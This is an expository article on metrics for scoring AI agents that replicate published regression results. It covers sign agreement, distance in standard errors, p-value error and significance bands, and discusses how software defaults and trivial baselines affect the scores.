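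The 94.4 percent comes from rerunning code, most of which already worked. In this workflow, Claude coordinates the steps and handles errors, but ordinary program code does all the statistical calculations. The workflow had to repair ten replication packages, for instance by installing missing software or replacing outdated commands, and nine of those papers then reproduced fully. The result shows that an AI-run workflow can get published code to run on a large scale, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent can write the regression itself.

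Kohler and colleagues tested in 2026 how well AI agents replicate published results. More than 40 percent of the coefficients that the strongest agents produced matched the published values exactly after rounding. Exact match is a harsh standard for agents that have to guess undocumented steps.

Even the original code can fail an exact-match test if the method has random steps, so Alizadeh and colleagues dropped tasks whose results varied between runs. In one Bayesian model, the coefficient for age came out as 0.43, 0.40 and 0.41 in different runs.

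Requiring every answer in a paper to be right lowers the score further. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 got 93.4 percent of tasks right, but it got every task right in only 78.0 percent of papers. For Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1 and 35.8 percent. An agent has more chances to fail on a paper with 35 coefficients than on one with five, so scores by paper also depend on how many results each paper contributes.

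A replication can match the published coefficients exactly and still report a different number of observations. In the voting-by-mail replication, Claude Code translated the original Stata code into Python and matched every coefficient. But for three columns it had 1,998 observations where the paper reported 1,881, so a scorer who compared observation counts would have marked the replication wrong. Straus, using R, also got 1,998. Straus and Hall think the likely reason is that programs treat singletons differently. These are records that are alone in their fixed-effect group, such as the only record for a county. The group's intercept fits a singleton perfectly, so it has no influence on the coefficient, and some programs drop it from the count.

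### Sign agreement

Sign agreement measures whether the agent found an effect in the same direction as the published result. In April 2026, the seven agents tested by Kohler and colleagues matched the sign of 75 to 91 percent of the coefficients they produced. These figures leave out coefficients for which an agent gave no answer.

The agents' sign-match rates look less impressive next to a simple baseline. Always guessing "positive" would match the sign of 68 percent of the published coefficients without using any data. The worst agent beat this by 7 percentage points and the best by 23, out of a possible 32. The worst agent therefore achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement and the best about 70 percent.

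GPT-5.4 had both the best score, 91 percent on the OpenCode scaffold, and the worst, 75 percent on mini-SWE-agent, another open-source scaffold. On OpenCode it made more than twice as many tool calls as any other set-up. Kohler and colleagues caution that differences in accuracy may partly reflect how much computation each agent used.

An agent can get the sign right and still make a very large error, as when it reports 1,200 instead of 12.0. A wrong sign is sometimes harmless. If the agent codes the training variable as 1 for people who did *not* complete the programme, its coefficient is −12.0. The regression is the same, but a reader who overlooked the changed label would draw the opposite conclusion. For a coefficient of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.02, the published sign is itself nearly random, so it hardly matters whether the agent matches it. Sign agreement is most useful for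 coefficients that are clearly different from zero, and a study that pools all coefficients mixes these with many that are not.

Chen and colleagues report two direction rates for their agent with econometric tools and don't explain the difference. For published papers, the rate is 87.41 percent in their results table and 93 percent in their text. For coursework, it is 92.59 percent in the table and 95 percent in the text. The 93 percent may come from the table's row for code that ran, which is 93.33 percent. Or it may exclude runs that crashed, since 87.41 divided by 93.33 is 93.7 percent, though that would round to 94. The table is the safer source because its figures for all four set-ups use the same definition.

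The 87.41 percent can't fairly be ranked against the 91 percent of Kohler and colleagues either, because it appears to count crashed runs as wrong and its tasks came with full specifications. Chen and colleagues also don't give a baseline for guessing, so readers can't tell from the score alone how much better the agent did than always answering "positive".

### Distance in standard errors

Distance in standard errors compares the agent's mistake with the uncertainty in the published estimate. It works well for coefficients near zero, and it is the same whether the paper reports earnings in dollars or thousands of dollars, as long as the agent uses the paper's units. But it requires a printed standard error, which about a sixth of the coefficients in the 48 papers lacked.

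Kohler and colleagues check whether the agent's coefficient is within 1.96 standard errors of the published one, which is the same as checking whether it is inside the published 95 percent confidence interval. Over 80 percent of the best agent's coefficients were within this limit, as were more than half of the worst agent's. Leaving out tables of descriptive statistics made little difference.

This test is lenient. In the training example, it accepts any coefficient from 2.2 to 21.8, so an agent could report a fifth of the published effect, or nearly double it, and still pass. When a result is not significant at the 5 percent level, the interval includes zero, so an agent can pass with the wrong sign. An agent could also pass on every such result by answering zero, without running a regression.

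Because the limit is set in standard errors, it also allows for differences between random samples, but an agent that recomputes a published result uses the same sample. A faithful rerun should match the published result exactly, apart from rounding and any random steps in the method. Rounding alone can put an answer at most 0.01 standard errors from the printed 12.0.

A threshold of 1.96 standard errors is generous for recomputation, because even a study with new data would usually pass. Suppose another team repeats the training study perfectly with 2,000 different people from the same population. Both estimates contain sampling error, so the standard error of the gap between them is √2 × 5.0, or about 7.1. They have about an 83 percent chance of differing by less than 1.96 × 5.0 = 9.8. A flawless study of different people would therefore pass about as often as the best agent did with the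 original data. The agent's errors follow a different pattern, because it gets many coefficients exactly right and some very wrong. But a pass rate of just over 80 percent is much less impressive for recomputation than for a new study.

A stricter limit, such as 0.1 standard errors, would suit recomputation better. Kohler and colleagues plot the share of coefficients within each distance, so readers can apply their own limit. There is no natural cutoff, and any limit in standard errors is harder to meet in a large study. Using an earlier year's prices moves the training coefficient by $2.40, which is 0.48 standard errors with 2,000 people and within the 1.96 limit. With 200,000 people, the standard error would be about $0.50, so the same mistake would be 4.8 standard errors and exceed the limit.

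Distance in standard errors is therefore better for judging whether a mistake matters than for detecting one. If an agent's coefficient is 0.1 standard errors from the original, a reader would probably reach the same conclusion from either number, even though the agent may have dropped 130 people from the sample.

Mismatched units produce the largest distances. Kohler and colleagues looked informally at coefficients that were very far from the originals. Most were far off because the comparison had not adjusted for differences in units, such as when a paper reports dollars but its data are in cents. An agent that runs the right regression on such data gets 1,200 instead of 12.0, which is 237.6 standard errors away. Other large distances were the agent's fault, such as when it chose the wrong one of several similar datasets.

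How serious this error is depends on what the score is for. The agent has recovered the statistical relationship, but a policymaker who read "$1,200 a week" would be badly misled. For their letter grades, Kohler and colleagues may rescale an answer that appears to be off by a power of ten. This can convert cents to dollars or proportions to percentages, but not monthly to annual earnings, which differ by a factor of 12. Rescaling could also hide a real error that happens to be close to a factor of ten.

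The standard error helps distinguish a mistake in units from a different regression. If the agent works in cents instead of dollars, the coefficient and its standard error are both multiplied by 100, so a coefficient of 12 with a standard error of 5 becomes 1,200 with a standard error of 500. If only the coefficient were 100 times too large, a mistake in units could not explain it.

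## How errors in the standard error reach the p-value

An agent can match a published coefficient exactly and still report the wrong p-value, because several choices in a regression change the standard error but not the coefficient. Clustering by town was one such choice in the training example.

In a large sample, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × (1 − Φ(*z*)), where *z* = |*b*| / *s*

As before, *b* is the coefficient and *s* its standard error. The p-value depends only on their ratio, *z* = *b*/*s*. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. For the published training result, *z* is 2.4 and Φ(2.4) is 0.9918, so the p-value is 2 × (1 − 0.9918), or 0.016.

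### Choices that change only the standard error

The conventional formula for standard errors assumes that the unexplained part of the outcome is equally variable for every observation. Robust standard errors drop this assumption and use each observation's residual, the gap between its actual and predicted outcome. Residuals tend to be too small, and versions such as HC1, HC2 and HC3 correct for this in different ways. The manual entry for Stata's *regress* command compares fuel use relative to weight for foreign and domestic cars in a sample of 74. The coefficient is 0.246 in every case, but the standard error is 0.0549 with the conventional formula, 0.0679 with HC1, 0.0685 with HC2 and 0.0700 with HC3.

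Stata uses the conventional formula by default. So does statsmodels, the main Python package for regressions, as the user josef explained in a 2021 mailing-list thread, *Standard Errors assume that the covariance matrix of the errors is correctly specified*. Programs differ in which robust standard errors they compute. Stata's `robust` option gives HC1, while the standard function in R's sandwich package gives HC3. If a paper mentions only "robust standard errors", the agent has to guess the version.

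Defaults can also change between versions of the same package. Since version 0.13, the R package fixest has used conventional standard errors by default for every regression. Earlier versions clustered them by default when the regression had fixed effects. An agent that reruns an old script on a new installation could get the published coefficients with the wrong standard errors.

No rule of thumb can correct such a mismatch, because the direction of the error varies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) fitted the same regression for 34 companies and divided each HC3 standard error by the conventional one. The ratio ranged from 0.685 to 1.775. Switching from the conventional formula to HC3 would change a p-value of 0.050 to 0.004 at the lowest ratio and 0.27 at the highest.

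Clustering can make a larger difference. The same Stata manual entry regresses the logarithm of wages on age, age squared and job tenure, using about 28,100 observations on 4,700 women. These are the results for age:

| Type of standard error | Coefficient | Standard error | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.0752 | 0.0035 | 21.65 |
| Clustered by person | 0.0752 | 0.0046 | 16.45 |
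| Clustered by person and education level | 0.0752 | 0.0184 | 4.09 |

Adding education level as a second clustering variable quadruples the standard error. An agent that reads "we cluster standard errors" and picks the wrong level can therefore miss the published standard error by much more than one that picks the wrong version of HC.

Even two programs that cluster at the same level can disagree, because they apply different small-sample corrections. A common correction multiplies the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by

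*G* / (*G* − 1) × (*n* − 1) / (*n* − *K*)

where *G* is the number of clusters, *n* the number of observations and *K* the number of coefficients that count towards the correction. Programs disagree about *K* when a regression has fixed effects. The fixest documentation shows the consequences for a regression of investment on capital, with 200 observations on 10 firms, fixed effects for firm and year, and clustering by firm. The values of *K* below are the ones that reproduce its results.

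| Software | Correction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| R, plm | None | 0.0569 |
| R, lfe | *K* = 2 | 0.0602 |
| R, fixest; Stata, `xtreg` | *K* = 21 | 0.0633 |
| R, `lm` with sandwich | *K* = 30 | 0.0649 |

All of these programs give the same conventional standard error, except lfe, which was not in that comparison. With clustering, `lm` counts every fixed effect, while fixest and Stata leave out the firm effects because each firm lies within a single cluster. If the published standard error came from Stata, an agent using plm would get one 10.03 percent too low and narrowly miss even a 10 percent limit. An earlier edition of the fixest documentation attributes such differences to developers' choices, not bugs.

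These details matter most when an agent works in a different programming language from the original code. The developer of pyfixest, a Python version of the R package fixest, writes in *On Small Sample Corrections* that reproducing fixest's corrections took longer than expected. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a hypothesis-testing agent that works in R, partly because Python's statistical packages often have different defaults for degrees of freedom and robust variances.

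Two programs can agree on both the coefficient and the standard error but disagree on the p-value. The formula above uses the normal distribution. With few observations or clusters, many programs instead use the t distribution, which has fatter tails and gives larger p-values. The t distribution depends on the degrees of freedom, which Stata sets to the number of clusters minus one for clustered data. An example in the manual entry for Stata's *robust* command has 69 cars in five clusters and a t-statistic of −1.78. The p-value is 0.149 with four degrees of freedom, but would be 0.074 under the normal distribution. The Python package statsmodels uses the normal distribution for robust and clustered results unless the user sets an option, and according to its documentation the difference may be substantial when there are few groups. Stata's older `hreg` command set the degrees of freedom to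 the number of observations minus one, which made p-values too small when there were few clusters, according to a Stata support page.

Bootstrap standard errors vary randomly. If the estimates from the resamples are roughly normal, this random error is about 1/√(2*B) of the standard error, where *B* is the number of resamples, or 7 percent for 100 resamples and 2 percent for 1,000. Two researchers who each draw 1,000 resamples with different seeds would get standard errors within 1 percent of each other only about a quarter of the time. An agent can therefore follow the published method and still usually differ from the published standard error by more than 1 percent.

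### How far the p-value moves

Suppose the agent's standard error is too large by a proportion *e*, so that it equals *s*(1 + *e*). The agent's *z* is then *z* / (1 + *e*), which for small *e* is lower than the correct value by about *z* × *e*. The p-value rises by 2φ(*z*) for each unit that *z* falls, where φ(*z*) is the height of the normal bell curve at *z*. Multiplying the two gives

change in p ≈ 2 × φ(*z*) × *z* × *e*

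This is largest at *z* = 1, where the derivative of *z*φ(*z*), φ(*z*)(1 − *z*²), is zero. The table shows how the p-value changes when the standard error is 10 percent too large.

| Correct *z* | Correct p-value | Agent's p-value | Actual change | Change by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.617 | 0.649 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| 1.0 | 0.317 | 0.363 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| 1.96 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
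| 5.0 | 0.0000006 | 0.0000055 | 0.0000049 | 0.0000015 |

A standard error that is 10 percent too large changes the p-value most at *z* = 1, where the result is far from significant with or without the error. At *z* = 1.96 the change is about half as large, but it can make a significant result insignificant at the 5 percent level. A standard error that is 10 percent too small has a slightly smaller effect there, lowering the p-value from 0.050 to 0.029.

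At *z* = 5 the p-value becomes almost ten times larger, but both values are so small that the absolute difference is negligible. Even an agent that doubled the standard error would report a p-value of only 0.012. Accurate p-values on strong results are therefore weak evidence that the standard errors are right.

The formula is unreliable for large errors. For example, clustering by town made the training study's standard error 30 percent too large. The formula then gives a p-value of 0.049, but the correct value is 0.065.

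### How often agents get the standard error right

In June 2025, Chen and colleagues scored standard errors separately from coefficients. These are their results for tasks from published papers, with GPT-4o in all four set-ups.

| | Python script, one attempt | Stata script, one attempt | General agent | Agent with econometric tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error within 1% | 11.58% | 22.37% | 16.67% | 24.56% |
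| Standard error within 10% | 20.53% | 28.95% | 38.60% | 43.86% |
| Median standard-error error | 1.84% | 0.00% | 9.71% | 8.82% |

The agent with econometric tools got 46.67 percent of coefficients within 1 percent, nearly twice its rate for standard errors, but the two rates seem to cover different sets of runs. The coefficient rate fits all 135 runs (three for each of 45 tasks), since 46.67 percent of 135 is 63. The standard-error percentages fit a total of 114 runs, which suggests that seven tasks had no standard error to score. This would also explain why the agent's rate of perfect replication, 27.41 percent, is higher than its rate of accurate standard errors, even though a perfect replication is supposed to require an accurate standard error.

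The gap remains without the seven tasks, which account for 21 runs. Even if the agent got the coefficient within 1 percent in all 21, it did so in at least 42 of the other 114 runs. It got the standard error within 1 percent in only 28 of those 114, so at least 14 of them had an accurate coefficient and an inaccurate standard error.

Differences between statistical programs probably explain some of these cases. The Stata scripts, written in the same language used for most of the published results, matched 34 coefficients and 34 standard errors to within 1 percent. On coursework, where both the agent and the solutions used Python, the agent's standard errors were off by a median of only 0.34 percent, though the coursework was easier in other ways too.

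Uncertainty about which type of standard error to use is a less likely explanation, because the prompts specify the type. Of the 45 paper tasks, 29 involve an adjustment to the standard errors. The agent got both the coefficient and the standard error within 5 percent in 37.9 percent of runs on those 29 tasks and in 37.5 percent of runs on the other 16.

A different estimation method can also distort the standard error more than the coefficient. In the coursework task on smoking and birth weight, GPT-4o's Stata script matched smokers with similar non-smokers instead of running the requested regression. The coefficient was 5 percent off (−218.9 instead of −207.7), but the standard error was 37 percent too large (7.56 instead of 5.51).

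Later agents did better with less help. In the 2026 test by Kohler and colleagues, more than 40 percent of the standard errors that the strongest agents produced matched the published values exactly after rounding, similar to their rate for coefficients. This figure isn't comparable with Chen and colleagues' 24.56 percent, because it excludes missing answers and because a standard error printed with one or two significant digits is easy to match.

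### When the reference p-value is itself uncertain

Because papers seldom print p-values, an evaluator usually has to calculate the reference p-value from the rounded coefficient and standard error in the paper. A coefficient printed as 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, and a standard error printed as 0.01 could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015. The *z* for this pair could therefore be anywhere from 0.015 / 0.015 = 1 to 0.025 / 0.005 = 5.

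| Printed result | Possible *z* | Possible p-value | p-value from the printed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (0.01) | 1.00 to 5.00 | 0.0000006 to 0.32 | 0.046 |
| 0.020 (0.010) | 1.86 to 2.16 | 0.031 to 0.063 | 0.046 |
| 12.0 (5.0) | 2.37 to 2.43 | 0.015 to 0.018 | 0.016 |

For the result in the top row, an agent could run the right regression, report a p-value of 0.20 and appear to be off by 0.15. One more decimal place removes most of this apparent error. Stars also help, since two stars normally mean a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, but some journals do not print them. It is most reliable to run the original code and record the unrounded results. Chen and colleagues' references probably have more digits than a typical table, because a median error of 0.00 percent would be hard to achieve against rounded numbers.

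The evaluator also has to choose a distribution. If a table doesn't give the number of clusters, readers can't tell whether a t-statistic of 1.78 means a p-value of 0.074, 0.149 or something in between.

The number in parentheses may not be a standard error. For one political science paper, the original R code printed p-values in parentheses from a randomization test, which compares the result with those from many random reassignments of the treatment. Kohler and colleagues' automated error analysis found that GLM-5, running on OpenCode, put HC1 standard errors in those cells instead. For the same table, the analysis flagged Claude Code for reporting two-sided p-values where the originals were one-sided. When the estimate has the predicted sign and the test is symmetric, a two-sided p-value is twice the one-sided one, so an agent's p-value can be off by a factor of two even if its coefficient,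 standard error and distribution are right.

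## P-value error: mean, median and share within tolerance

If *p* is the reference p-value and *q* is the agent's, the p-value error is the absolute difference |*q* − *p*|. It can never exceed 1, and unlike percentage error it doesn't involve dividing by a number that may be close to zero. Evaluators summarise it over many answers in three ways:

- Mean error: the sum of the errors divided by the number of answers
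- Median error: the middle error once they are in order of size
- Tolerance share: the percentage of answers whose error is below a chosen limit

Chen and colleagues reported the mean error, median error and share within tolerance in June 2025, with tolerance limits labeled "1%" and "10%". These are percentages of the reference value for coefficients and standard errors, but absolute gaps of 0.01 and 0.10 for p-values.

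The training result has a p-value of 0.016. Under an absolute limit of 0.01, any answer between 0.006 and 0.026 passes, while under a limit of 1 percent of the reference value, only answers between 0.0158 and 0.0162 pass. Under the looser absolute limit of 0.10, any answer up to 0.116 passes, so an agent could report a two-star result as having no stars and still pass. The agent that wrongly clustered by town reported 0.065, an error of about 0.05, which fails the 0.01 limit but passes the 0.10 limit.

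P-value error also does not depend on the sign or units of the coefficient. An agent that reverses the training variable and reports −12.0 gets a p-value of 0.016, as does an agent that works in cents and reports 1,200, so both have an error of zero.

### Perfect and partial replication

Chen and colleagues also combine the errors into two standards. Perfect replication requires errors within 1 percent for the coefficient and standard error and within 0.01 for the p-value. Partial replication requires errors within 5 percent for the coefficient and standard error and sets no condition on the p-value. In 135 runs on published papers, their GPT-4o agent with econometric tools met the perfect standard in 27.41 percent of runs and the partial standard in 37.78 percent.

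The coursework task on smoking and birth weight is an example of a perfect replication. The agent with econometric tools returned a coefficient of −207.86 and a standard error of 5.48, compared with −207.73 and 5.51 in the standard solution. The coefficient is off by 0.06 percent and the standard error by 0.4 percent, and both p-values are practically zero.

An agent that meets the perfect standard's conditions for the coefficient and the standard error will also meet its p-value condition, unless it uses a different distribution or a one-sided test. If the coefficient is 1 percent too large and the standard error 1 percent too small, *z* is about 2 percent too large. A given percentage error in *z* changes the p-value most at *z* = 1, where a 2 percent error changes it by about 2 × 0.242 × 0.02 = 0.0097, just inside the limit.

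The partial standard allows larger p-value errors. If the coefficient and standard error are each off by 5 percent in opposite directions, *z* changes by about 10 percent, which can turn a p-value of 0.050 into 0.076 or 0.030. A replication can therefore meet the partial standard even if the result is no longer significant at the 5 percent level.

The econometric tools helped the agent replicate more published results perfectly but made little difference to partial replication, which requires an answer within 5 percent. The agent with tools had 37 perfect replications, compared with 20 for the general agent, and 51 partial replications, compared with 48.

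The partial rate also varied by method. For the agent with tools, it was 77.78 percent on propensity-score tasks, 42.03 percent on ordinary and panel regressions and 12.5 percent on instrumental variables. The last figure represents three of 24 runs on only eight tasks.

The 27.41 percent rate probably overstates how often all three numbers were right, because it seems to include runs from the seven tasks with no standard error to score. Of the other 114 runs, at most 24.56 percent can have been perfect, because only that share had an accurate standard error.

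Chen and colleagues write that the agent perfectly replicated over 60 percent of coursework cases, but their results table gives 51.85 percent. They may have mistakenly used the share of coefficients within 1 percent, which was 62.96 percent.

### P-value errors on published papers

These are the p-value results of Chen and colleagues for tasks from published papers. All four set-ups used GPT-4o.

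| | Python script, one attempt | Stata script, one attempt | General agent | Agent with econometric tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean p-value error | 0.0385 | 0.0160 | 0.1371 | 0.0521 |
| Median p-value error | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| P-value within 0.01 | 15.79% | 27.63% | 43.86% | 50.00% |
| P-value within 0.10 | 24.21% | 35.53% | 66.67% | 77.19% |

The Stata scripts have the lowest mean and median errors, but the agent with econometric tools has the highest shares of p-values within tolerance. Most of the one-attempt scripts failed to run. As with coefficient errors, the mean and median appear to exclude these failed runs, while the shares within tolerance count them as misses.

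The two agents have the same median error, but the general agent's mean error is 2.6 times the other agent's. The mean includes the full size of every error, so a few very wrong answers can raise it. They don't affect the median, which depends only on the middle of the sorted list and is the same whether the worst answers are off by 0.1 or by 0.9.

A rough reconstruction from the published percentages gives 89 scored p-values for the general agent, 13 of them off by 0.10 or more, and 96 for the agent with tools, 8 of them off by that much. If the means cover these same answers, the general agent's errors add up to 0.1371 × 89 = 12.2. Its other 76 answers were each off by less than 0.10, and most by less than 0.01, so they can account for only about 3 of the 12.2. The 13 large errors must therefore have averaged at least 0.7. By the same arithmetic, the other agent's 8 large errors averaged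 less than 0.6.

An error of 0.7 usually means that the agent turned a clearly significant result into one far from significance, or the reverse. Small differences between statistical programs could not cause an error this large. The general agent made more of these gross errors than the agent with tools, and they were larger on average, but the median reflects neither difference.

An accurate p-value is weak evidence that the numbers behind it are accurate. The agent with tools got the p-value within 0.01 in 57 of 114 runs but the standard error within 1 percent in only 28, so at least 29 runs met the p-value tolerance but not the standard error tolerance. On coursework, it got 83.33 percent of p-values within 0.01 and 50 percent of standard errors within 1 percent.

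The general agent's answer to the smoking task would count as correct on every p-value measure in the table, even though its coefficient is half the size it should be and its standard error is nearly three times as large as it should be. The agent split the data into a training set and a test set, which is usual when building a model for prediction but not when estimating an effect. It got a coefficient of −103.76 with a standard error of 15.88. This estimate is 6.5 standard errors from zero, so its p-value is less than one in ten billion. The estimate in the standard solution is nearly 38 standard errors from zero, so its p-value is smaller still, but the difference between the two p-values is negligible.

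### An agent that always answers zero

Strong results are common in published tables, and any agent that finds a strong effect of some kind will report a p-value close to zero. An agent can therefore score well on p-values without running a regression.

Suppose a test has ten results. Seven have p-values so small that they print as 0.000, and the other three have p-values of 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6. An agent that always answers 0 is right on the first seven and off by 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6 on the rest. Its errors add up to 0.83, so its mean error is 0.083.

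The table compares it with two agents that do run the regressions. One gets every coefficient right but makes every standard error 10 percent too large, so it reports p-values of 0.049, 0.244 and 0.634 for the last three results. The other gets nine p-values exactly right but runs the wrong regression for one of the strong results and reports 0.90.

| | Always answers 0 | Standard errors 10% too large | Nine exact, one very wrong |
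|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Median error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Within 0.01 | 70% | 70% | 90% |
| Within 0.10 | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Correct significance level | 70% | 100% | 90% |

The last row uses four bands: below 0.01, 0.01 to 0.05, 0.05 to 0.10, and above 0.10.

All three agents have a median error of zero, so the median doesn't distinguish them. The share within 0.01 doesn't separate the agent that ran every regression with slightly wrong standard errors from the one that ran none and always answers 0. The mean does separate them, but it ranks the agent with nine exact answers below the one that always answers 0 because of a single error of 0.90. Only the share within 0.10 and the share of correct significance levels rank both of the other agents above the one that always answers 0.

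The constant answer's scores are also close to real ones. The agent with econometric tools got 50 percent of p-values on published papers within 0.01, 77.19 percent within 0.10 and 70.18 percent of significance levels right. This doesn't mean the agent was guessing, since the ten results are invented and the real tasks may include fewer strong results. But if more than half of the reference p-values are below 0.01, always answering 0 would have beaten the agent's 50 percent. Chen and colleagues don't report a constant answer's score, but anyone could calculate it from their public test sets.

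Kohler and colleagues report a baseline for signs, the 68 percent that an agent would get by always guessing "positive". A useful baseline for p-values would be the best score that a constant answer could get on the same tasks under each measure. The constant that minimises the mean error is the median of the reference p-values, which would be well above zero in a test made up mostly of null results.

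A baseline that always answers 0 never crashes, so if crashed runs count as misses, a real agent can score below it just because its code failed to run. Comparing the two only on tasks where the agent returned a number would separate the agent's accuracy from its reliability.

The evaluator can use the baseline to calculate how much of the possible improvement an agent achieved. In the invented test, always answering 0 gets 70 percent of p-values within 0.01, which leaves 30 percentage points to gain. An agent that scored 85 percent in a larger test with the same mix of results would have gained 15 of those points, or half the possible improvement.

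The constant answer can't count as a perfect replication, because that standard also requires the coefficient and the standard error to match. This is a good reason to prefer a joint standard to a p-value score alone.

### Why the same gap can matter more or less

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.07 when the published value is 0.03, and 0.64 when it is 0.60. Both errors are 0.04. The first moves a result from significant at the 5 percent level to not significant, and many readers would describe the finding differently. The second does not change the interpretation, because neither 0.60 nor 0.64 is evidence of an effect.

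The 5 percent threshold is only part of the reason. P-values are unevenly spaced as a measure of evidence, so a gap of 0.04 near zero represents a much larger change in the regression than the same gap near 0.6. Other scales make this visible:

| Reference p-value | Agent's p-value | Absolute gap | Gap in log₁₀(*p*) | Gap in *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
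| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

#### Percentages and logarithms

Kohler and colleagues measure the error in a p-value as a percentage of the printed value, as they do for coefficients. A replicated p-value of 0.07 is therefore 133 percent off a printed value of 0.03, while 0.64 is 7 percent off 0.60. In their 2026 test, GPT-5.4 on OpenCode had the lowest average percentage error for p-values, as it did for coefficients and standard errors.

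Percentage error can far exceed 100 percent when an agent overstates a p-value, but not when it understates one. An agent that reports 0.50 instead of 0.02 is off by 2,400 percent, while one that reports 0.02 instead of 0.50 is off by only 96 percent.

The rule that leaves errors above 300 percent out of the average is meant for differences in units, but p-values have no units. If an agent reports 0.05 instead of 0.01, its error is 400 percent and is left out, as is any larger error. The average therefore omits many cases in which an agent reported a significant result as insignificant, but includes those in which it reported an insignificant result as significant.

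The letter grades from the same test do include these errors, but they change abruptly at 0.001, where grading switches from absolute gaps to percentages. If the published p-value is 0.0009 and the agent reports 0.0030, the grade is a B. If the published p-value is 0.0010, the same answer is a 200 percent error and the grade is an E, although a reader would treat all three p-values alike.

Taking logarithms removes the asymmetry. The gap in log₁₀(*p*) between 0.02 and 0.50 is 1.4, whichever of the two the agent reported. But very small p-values then dominate the score. In the table, the gap between 0.000001 and 0.0001 is more than five times as large on this scale as the gap between 0.03 and 0.07, although it matters far less to a reader. Software also rounds very small p-values to zero, which has no logarithm, so the evaluator needs a floor, such as treating every p-value below 0.0001 as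 0.0001.

#### Test statistics

Comparing test statistics avoids some of these problems. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (November 2026) converts each p-value into the *z* that would produce it under the normal distribution. The *z* is positive if the estimate has the published sign and negative if it doesn't. The researchers start from p-values because they often use bootstrap and randomization tests, which give a p-value but no t-statistic. They raise any p-value below 0.0001 to 0.0001, which keeps every *z* between -3.89 and 3.89.

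They use this signed *z* to summarise many alternative specifications, but it would also work for scoring a replication. The error would be the gap between the agent's signed *z* and the reference. For the agent that reverses the training variable, the p-value error is zero but the gap in signed *z* is 4.8. When the agent's standard error is right, the gap equals the distance in standard errors. The measure also doesn't depend on units, so the agent that works in cents would have no error.

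The floor can hide a mistake. In the smoking task, the general agent's answer is about 31 units from the standard solution without the floor, but both answers become 3.89 once it is applied. The floor suits an evaluator who wants to know whether the strength of the evidence changed. An evaluator checking whether the agent ran the right regression would do better to omit it, or to look at the coefficient and standard error directly.

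Alizadeh and colleagues required z-scores to match to three decimals in their June 2026 test. One z-score in the published tables is 2.458, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.014. An agent that returned 2.468 would fail, although its p-value would differ by only 0.0004. Requiring an exact match is a good way to detect any departure from the original analysis, but it doesn't show whether the departure matters.

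#### Separate scores for significant and null results

The simplest remedy may be to keep the absolute error but report it separately for different kinds of results. In the invented test, the agent that always answers 0 is within 0.01 on all seven strong results and on none of the other three, a difference that can't be seen in the combined score of 70 percent.

Scoring null results separately requires more tasks. Chen and colleagues had only 45 from published papers, and a score based on five or six null results would be very noisy. The later test set from InferenceNet has 1,000 tasks, which should make separate scores easier to report if enough of its results are insignificant.

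*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* uses a separate standard for published claims of an effect in a given direction. The agent's estimate must have the published sign, a p-value of at most 0.10 and a size close to the published one. The agents, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, met all three conditions for 128 of 305 such claims, or 42 percent. Of the 177 failures, 137 had a p-value above 0.10. Not all of these were the agents' mistakes, because the agents usually had to rebuild the data from newer versions of the original databases.

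For 49 claims, only the p-value condition failed; the sign was right and the estimate was close to the published one. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.20 would allow 16 of them to pass. A cutoff at 0.10 treats these near misses the same as a p-value of 0.90, whereas a gap in *z* would distinguish them.

When a paper reports no effect, the agent's estimate only needs a p-value of at least 0.10. The agents met this standard for 12 of 16 null claims, or 75 percent. This test is much easier than the one for claims of an effect, which they passed 42 percent of the time. A valid regression of random numbers on other random numbers has a p-value of at least 0.10 about 90 percent of the time, so an agent that scrambled the data would be expected to pass on about 14 of the 16 null claims. For claims of an effect, it would get the published sign and a p-value of at most 0.10 only about 5 percent of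 the time, even before the check on size.

An agent can therefore meet the standard for null claims by losing most of the sample or merging two files incorrectly, because both errors tend to make a real relationship harder to detect. To show that an agent has recomputed a null result, an evaluator has to check that the coefficient and standard error are close to the published ones.

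## Significance-level correctness: when the agent's result falls in the wrong band

Significance-level correctness is the share of answers with the same number of stars as the reference value. The evaluator sorts every p-value into one of four bands and ignores its position within the band.

| P-value | Stars | *z* in a large sample |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | \*\*\* | Above 2.576 |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | \*\* | 1.960 to 2.576 |
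| 0.05 to 0.10 | \* | 1.645 to 1.960 |
| Above 0.10 | None | Below 1.645 |

The level error is the number of bands between the agent's answer and the reference. The agent that wrongly clustered the training result by town reported a p-value of 0.065 instead of 0.016, which drops the result from two stars to one, a level error of one. If it had reported 0.30, the level error would be two. An error of three means that one p-value is below 0.01 and the other is above 0.10. Chen and colleagues count errors of one, two and three but don't define their bands. An error of three requires at least four bands, so they presumably follow the usual star convention.

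Stars don't depend on the sign of the coefficient, so an agent that reverses the training variable and reports −12.0 still gets two stars. Alizadeh and colleagues avoid this by requiring the sign to match as well. Where a journal prints no stars, an evaluator has to work out the band from the rounded coefficient and standard error. A result printed as 0.02 (0.01) could belong to any of the four bands.

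Printed stars can also be wrong. In the 2014 immigration paper that Alizadeh and colleagues used, one odds ratio has two stars, but its z-score of 2.458 should get only one under the table's legend. An agent that reproduces the results correctly can therefore match only 71 of the 72 markers, or 98.6 percent. Evaluators have to follow each table's legend to catch such mistakes, because the p-value of 0.014 would get two stars in most economics journals.

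### How often GPT-4o got the band right

These are the June 2025 results of Chen and colleagues for tasks from published papers.

| | Python script, one attempt | Stata script, one attempt | General agent | Agent with econometric tools |
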